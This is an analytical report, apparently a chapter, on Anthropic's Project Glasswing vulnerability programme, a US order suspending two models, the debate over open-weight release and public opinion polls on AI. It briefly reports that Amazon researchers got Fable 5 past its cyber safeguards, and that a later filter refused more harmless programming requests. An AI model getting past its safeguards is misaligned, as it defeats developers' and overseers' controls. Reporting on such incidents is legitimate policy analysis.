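
In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

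In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best available tools. The 200 or so participants were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need them.

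CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied figures. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, just 33 organisations did. If the organisations that found the most flaws were also the most likely to supply figures, extrapolating from their results would overstate the total.

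Far fewer flaws had fixes. The following table compares four counts, which cover different sets of flaws.

| Flaws counted | Number of flaws | Known fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, to 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, to 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| All findings in Anthropic's public record, as VulnCheck counted them in November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
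| Flaws found by partners and Anthropic, as announced in October | About 135,000 | 9,300 patches | 7% |

The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. The early November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The lowest share comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in how people judge a rival way of finding them.

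VulnCheck's percentage includes many findings that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them, so it fairly measures how much of the total work remained, but not how quickly maintainers worked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure of 217 as the result of Project Glasswing as a whole, but that figure leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products.

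Even the most favourable figure is low. If Anthropic's reports arrived at a steady pace before and after 22 May, maintainers working at the speed Commey assumed for typical defenders would have dealt with about half of them by November. At the speed assumed for slow defenders, they would have dealt with about 14 percent, close to the actual 12 percent. The real position may be worse, because Commey's rates count only installed protection, and a patch protects nobody until users install it. But Anthropic may not know about every fix.

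One reason is that checking a report takes work. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to an early update from Anthropic. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that reviewers had by then confirmed 1,726, including 1,094 of high or critical severity. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. VulnCheck found that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. It also counted 1,654 duplicates, nearly eight times the number of fixes it found.

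Curl may be unusual, because experts have searched its code for years and the easy flaws are gone. But Anthropic acknowledged the general problem in June, when it said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Its launch funding had gone mainly to using the model. The partners could also use Mythos Preview to write patches, but somebody still had to review them.

### Who chose the defenders

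A common complaint about Glasswing is that one private company, Anthropic, decided who would be safer. The launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Any sensible list of important software companies would include these four, so their selection doesn't show favouritism. But a hospital or small software company that wanted access could not appeal to anyone outside Anthropic, and Anthropic's commercial partners got a head start over their smaller competitors.

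Choosing defenders also required political judgement. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a foreign organisation that, it said, had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any government threat. A wider programme is likely to create more such disputes.

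In October Anthropic replaced the single list with three levels of access, and many more defenders can now apply. The first level covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and is open to applications from security teams, operators of essential services, open-source maintainers and experienced researchers. The second allows simulated attacks, and only organisations can apply. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight control. CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

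### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and went on general sale. Anthropic switched both off three days later.

The cause was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a government licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

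The order restricted access by nationality, so Anthropic could not serve a French citizen even in Texas but was allowed to serve an American in Paris. The company could estimate a customer's location from an internet address, but not their nationality. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could comply only by cutting off everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5.

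The dispute began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the concern to the government. Anthropic and the government gave very different accounts of what followed.

| Question | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It allowed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do |
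| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, according to the presidential adviser David Sacks | No, according to a source close to the company |
| Had officials approved the release? | Anthropic failed to honour a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity | The government had explicitly approved it |
| Was China involved? | The letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | Officials did not raise Chinese access in their discussions of the bypass |

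*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the risk named in the letter. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos, but it is unclear why they suspected this. An official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

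Anthropic later reported that older models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack that the Amazon researchers had obtained. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. These were the company's own tests, but more than 100 security experts and executives also asked the government to lift the order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They argued that other models could do the same work and that the order deprived defenders of good tools.

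The evidence Anthropic published concerns only this one technique. Officials may also have worried that somebody would find a broader one, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that someone probably will eventually. But the same is true of every developer's safeguards. A government that recalled models for this reason would have to recall all of them or explain why one was different. Nolan reports that an official explained the difference to Axios by saying that no other model on the market exceeded the capability level of Mythos.

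On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

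### A single point of control

The order worked as a recall. Within hours of a letter, nobody could use two of the world's strongest models, and when they returned, every user had the new safeguards. If Fable 5 had been doing serious harm, such a fast and complete recall would have been extremely valuable. An open model can't be recalled this way, because its owner can publish a safer version but cannot make anybody install it.

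The same control lets a government cut off users for a bad reason, or for one it does not disclose. The letter gave no details of the danger, and no court or independent body reviewed the order before it took effect. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute, and nobody has shown that it was. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. That uncertainty is harmful because a company that fears retaliation may be less willing to criticise the government or tell it about problems.

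Users abroad had no say. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5, and politicians in Britain and France called for less dependence on American models. The order also ended access to Mythos 5 for the defenders Anthropic had chosen, including American ones.

The damage was limited because there were several developers and several models. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If a single project had owned every frontier model, one letter could have stopped all of them. But the government's influence extended beyond one company. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. The Straits Times quotes Altman as saying he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

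The government may not have had the legal power to issue the order. Under its own published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, in Mondaq) points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The order's withdrawal left the general question open. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that export rules cover things that cross borders, but a hosted model's weights stay in the United States while people everywhere use the model.

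The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider checking their customers' nationality, which could prepare them for another order. A future order could then spare American users. It would also be easier to issue, because cutting off only foreigners would cause fewer complaints at home.

### Kimi K3 and the campaign for open weights

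Moonshot AI's plan to publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July started a different argument, because nobody could switch the model off afterwards. Some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models, partly because they believed Chinese developers had trained them on the outputs of American models.

Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, argued that open models are "inherently decelerationist", since few investors will fund a frontier model if a free one will soon do nearly as well. He also warned that if open weights became the norm, the state would end up providing AI as a public service. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that both claims misunderstand how markets create value. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes the same reply and argues that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread.

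Ball's first claim supports open weights for anyone who wants the frontier to advance more slowly. Bostrom expected openness to speed it up, because published work helps rivals catch up and puts pressure on the leader to move faster. Free models may do both, reducing the money available for the largest training runs while giving the remaining competitors less time for safety. No measurement yet shows which effect is larger. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so its employees have a commercial reason to emphasise the harm to investment.

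The technology industry campaigned against restrictions, and an open letter that month was titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Like chip makers, cloud companies and start-ups that support open weights have a commercial interest in them. Cloud companies rent out the computers that run open models, and start-ups save the cost of training or licensing a model of their own. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. Just Security makes a similar case on behalf of governments, universities and public-interest groups that could never train a frontier model. It argues that if the United States stopped its developers from releasing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow.

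Tech Policy Press agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty would be easiest to enforce against companies with customers and property in the United States. Moonshot could publish weights from Beijing whether or not it met an American standard, so the rule might mostly burden the American developers that the campaign wanted to help.

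When Moonshot decided to release Kimi K3, anyone with suitable computers could run it. Everyone else still depended on hosting companies, though they could choose among them. Future access is less certain. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but they depend on Moonshot and Beijing for the next one. A European company that switched to Kimi after the Fable 5 order would be safe from a sudden shutdown but might still fall behind if later models were withheld.

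### Why Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's response to the July attack on its systems is the best-known example of open weights helping a defender. In Commey's account, the company's staff turned to GLM 5.2 only after hosted models had refused to help, though some retellings say that the company had no access to closed models.

The difference matters because vetted access is another possible remedy for refusals. Anthropic's first level of vetted access, introduced three months later, covers responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, which is what Hugging Face needed to do. Punto Informatico reports that applicants must verify their identity and have a subscription. A company that had already qualified might have received help from a stronger model than GLM 5.2.

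But many victims will not have applied for access before an attack, and they may not have time to wait while an application is checked. A vetted defender can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, as the Glasswing partners did in June. An open model avoids both problems and lets the victim keep confidential records of the attack in-house. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it was more skilled at running one than most victims would be, and it had an interest in showing that they work.

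### What export controls can still reach

A government that wants to limit an open model after its release has to control something other than the files. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points. Controls at the main candidate points affect the next model much more than weights that are already published.

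| What the government controls | Effect on weights already published | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | Almost none, because people everywhere have copies | Could stop an American release in advance, but not a Chinese one |
| Advanced chips | Makes large models harder to run for many users | Slows training, unless the developer already has enough chips |
| Sales to a named developer | None | Deprives the developer of American equipment and software |
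| Hosted access to American models | None | Could make it harder to train on their answers |

The American government has not previously restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration then chose not to enforce the rule. Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with freedom of speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled against a similar requirement for encryption software, partly because programmers use source code to express ideas. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, since nobody can read them the way programmers read source code.

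Chip controls do more to limit the amount of misuse than to prevent it entirely. Few individuals could run Kimi K3, but a state or a large criminal group could obtain or rent enough chips, and smaller open models need far fewer. Chip controls also make it harder for hospitals and universities in the affected countries to run the same model for good purposes.

In July the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to Uren. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on that list. Listing could slow a company's next model, but it would not remove existing copies of its last one. A broader objection, published in Lawfare, is that denying rivals access to AI does not keep the United States ahead.

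Stopping Chinese developers from learning from American models would require control over hosted access, which raises the same legal question as the Fable 5 order. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, the government can require a licence before a Chinese developer uses one, but it can also cut off a hospital in London. The government would still have to detect the developer. Anthropic already forbids the use of its models from China, and a developer that evades that ban through a foreign intermediary could try to evade a licence requirement the same way.

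## Surveys of experts and the public

A government that wants to slow AI development or restrict access to AI needs public support, and surveys are the most direct evidence of whether it would have any. They can show what people want and expect, and whether a common rule would be popular, but they can't show which choice is safer.

### How fast people want AI to advance

AI researchers are much more divided than the American public over how fast AI should progress. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, 27 percent preferred the current pace, and the rest divided fairly evenly between slower and faster. Almost 16 percent wanted much faster progress, about three times as many as wanted much slower progress.

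*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, although people with strong opinions may still have been more willing to take part. The researchers answered long before the accidents of 2026, so their views may have changed.

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed people from a panel that it recruits by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than an open online panel.

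Other polls found similar views. In a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71 percent said AI was moving "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Well before this year's accidents, in July 2023, 72 percent of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8 percent preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a cautious approach, commissioned that poll.

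People who think AI is moving too fast may still oppose a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely.

### How a mention of China changes the answer

The clearest comparison comes from America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group associated with the politician Newt Gingrich. It asked people whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. The second time, 33 percent preferred speed, which the group calls a 14 percent increase. It probably means 14 percentage points, which would make the first figure 19 percent.

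The real effect of mentioning China could be smaller than measured. People who hear about a threat and are then asked the same question again can tell which answer the pollster has in mind, and some will give it. A better test would mention China to a randomly chosen half of the sample and not to the other half. Even after the warning, two-thirds of the sample did not choose speed.

Separate polls show that the wording of the rest of the question also affects the answers. The table compares two polls that mention China, from *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and Napolitan News Service (2026), with two that don't, from *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) and *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News).

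| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, undated | The use of AI is moving too quickly | It is moving at the right pace, or too slowly | About 60% to 36% |
| Axios Harris, 2025, in The Daily Beast | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
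| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation of companies is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |

Support for caution was highest in a question that mentioned China, probably because hardly anyone objects to being careful. It was lowest when the cautious answer meant strict government regulation with a stated drawback. The polls had different samples and dates, so the 37-point gap between the last two rows doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

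The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, is more informative because the same people answered every version. It offered them three policies, two at a time: no regulation of AI models, "guardrails" (mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models), and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than existing AI until research proved it safe.

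| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Sixty-three percent of voters chose a ban when the alternative was inaction, but only 21 percent did when guardrails were an option. Campaigners for and against a ban could each cite one of these figures accurately. At least 42 percent of the sample must have chosen the ban in one question but not in the other. These answers are consistent, because a person can like guardrails best and still prefer a ban to nothing. The result suggests that a ban is popular mainly as an alternative to inaction. The institute also described guardrails favourably, as a way to prevent bioweapons and loss of control, and mentioned no costs.

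In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Such questions tend to exaggerate support, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Its survey included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose", and reversed the scores for the second before averaging them, so that someone who agrees with everything ends up near the middle.

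Polls can also appear to disagree because pollsters group the answers differently. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked how important it was for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", and its *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives 43 percent for "extremely" or "very" important. Much of the gap comes from which answers each organisation counted, since another 34 percent of Pew's respondents said "somewhat important", which would bring its total to 77 percent.

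Experts' answers also depend on wording. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for deciding how much time there is for safety work.

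### Wanting to slow down and stay ahead

Americans often say they want slower AI development and also want to beat China. In the September CBS News poll, people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Totals like these don't show how many people hold both views, since the two groups may include different people.

In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that slightly less than half considered it highly important for the government to prioritise competing with China. If that share was 45 percent, between 9 and 45 percent of adults held both views.

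The AI Policy Institute poll gives a higher minimum. Asked to choose between safety reviews of advanced models and helping American companies develop AI quickly, 69 percent chose the reviews. Asked to choose between maintaining America's strategic advantage and giving developers freedom to innovate, 71 percent chose the advantage. At least 40 percent must therefore have chosen both safety reviews and strategic advantage. However, neither question made respondents choose between those two goals.

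Change Research, a polling company with many Democratic clients, asked voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In the company's March 2025 survey, majorities had supported both stricter rules and keeping the American lead. Together the surveys suggest that many voters want both but would put safety first. The loss was hypothetical, though, and the same voters might feel differently if China released a clearly better model.

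Slower AI development and an American lead are conflicting goals only if the United States slows down alone. Someone who wants both therefore has a reason to support a rule that also binds other countries, but may oppose unilateral restraint.

Many people also have a mistaken picture of who is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. On Epoch AI's index, every leading model since 2023 had been American. When a pollster asks whether stricter rules are worth losing the lead, many respondents may believe the United States has already lost it. Some of them will see little to lose by slowing down, and others will want to catch up.

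### Opinions about open release

The polling on openness is much weaker. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, also for the AI Policy Institute. The article suggests that voters may be sceptical of "open-source" AI but gives no percentage. It reports that 63 percent thought exporting powerful models to potential adversaries such as China should be illegal, while 14 percent disagreed. In the institute's June 2026 poll, 64 percent supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with adversaries, and 16 percent opposed them.

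The 2026 question is only limited evidence that these voters would oppose open release, though they might, since open weights would reach those countries too. The question didn't cover free downloads, or what universities, small companies and defenders would lose without them. It also combined software with hardware, and a voter may care mostly about chips.

Another question in the 2024 poll mixed openness with speed. Respondents could choose either a "careful controlled approach", which meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and adversaries could use, or moving as fast as possible to be first. Neither option suited a voter who wanted fast research and tightly restricted models. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach.

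*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, found that a strong majority wanted institutions to review work for potential harms before publishing it. The researchers answered in 2019, when the model in dispute was GPT-2, and the review they supported could still end in full release. The technology industry's open letter on open weights doesn't show how many people disagree with it, because only supporters signed. None of this evidence establishes a majority for or against releasing the weights of today's strongest models.

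### Who people want in charge

Polls about control of AI usually cover who should supervise AI companies, not how many companies there should be. Voters in two polls preferred government to industry by more than two to one. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara, 61 percent wanted government to oversee AI but were split over which part should do it, with 26 percent choosing state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Another 28 percent chose the technology industry, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. The AI Policy Institute found similar support for government, with 62 percent favouring safety standards led by the federal government and 24 percent favouring standards led by companies.

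Americans have little confidence in either technology executives or the federal government to regulate AI. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 82 percent did not trust technology executives to do so. Fox News found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In October 2026, two-thirds of 2,545 adults said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but 49 percent trusted neither party to handle it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports these figures, reprinting ABC News' account of the poll.

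None of these questions offered a single national project as an answer. A voter who wants the government to test models may not want it to own them, so the results don't favour either side in the argument over merging developers. Any project that combined companies and government would have to deal with distrust of both. Some researchers share the worry about power. In the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, participants most often raised the concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors. The participants were leading researchers discussing one scenario, not a representative sample of the field.

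### Support for a common rule

Americans would probably support a domestic rule covering every developer if it required safety checks. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65 percent wanted mandatory government review of the most advanced models before release, and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Republicans favoured mandatory review by 62 to 24 percent. However, review before release wouldn't limit the pace of research, and the same voters preferred guardrails to a ban.

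Support for international rules is weaker. When the poll's respondents were told that China might continue without restrictions, 55 percent favoured working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 49 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international limit on AI development. A treaty that relied on promises would therefore be hard to defend to American voters, so inspections would matter politically as well as technically.

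*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was strong in all seven and highest in China, Britain and the United States. But the statement left open what the regulation should do. A Chinese respondent may have been thinking of fraud or censorship and an American one of jobs, and either could agree without accepting slower progress.

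Machine-learning researchers may be less interested than the American public in managing the risks of competition between the United States and China. They rated the importance of reducing these risks at 1.77 out of 3, whereas the public rated it at 2.52. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the question's wording could also explain the gap. The question was about companies and governments carefully managing the risks, and a researcher might take the risks seriously but doubt that either could manage them.
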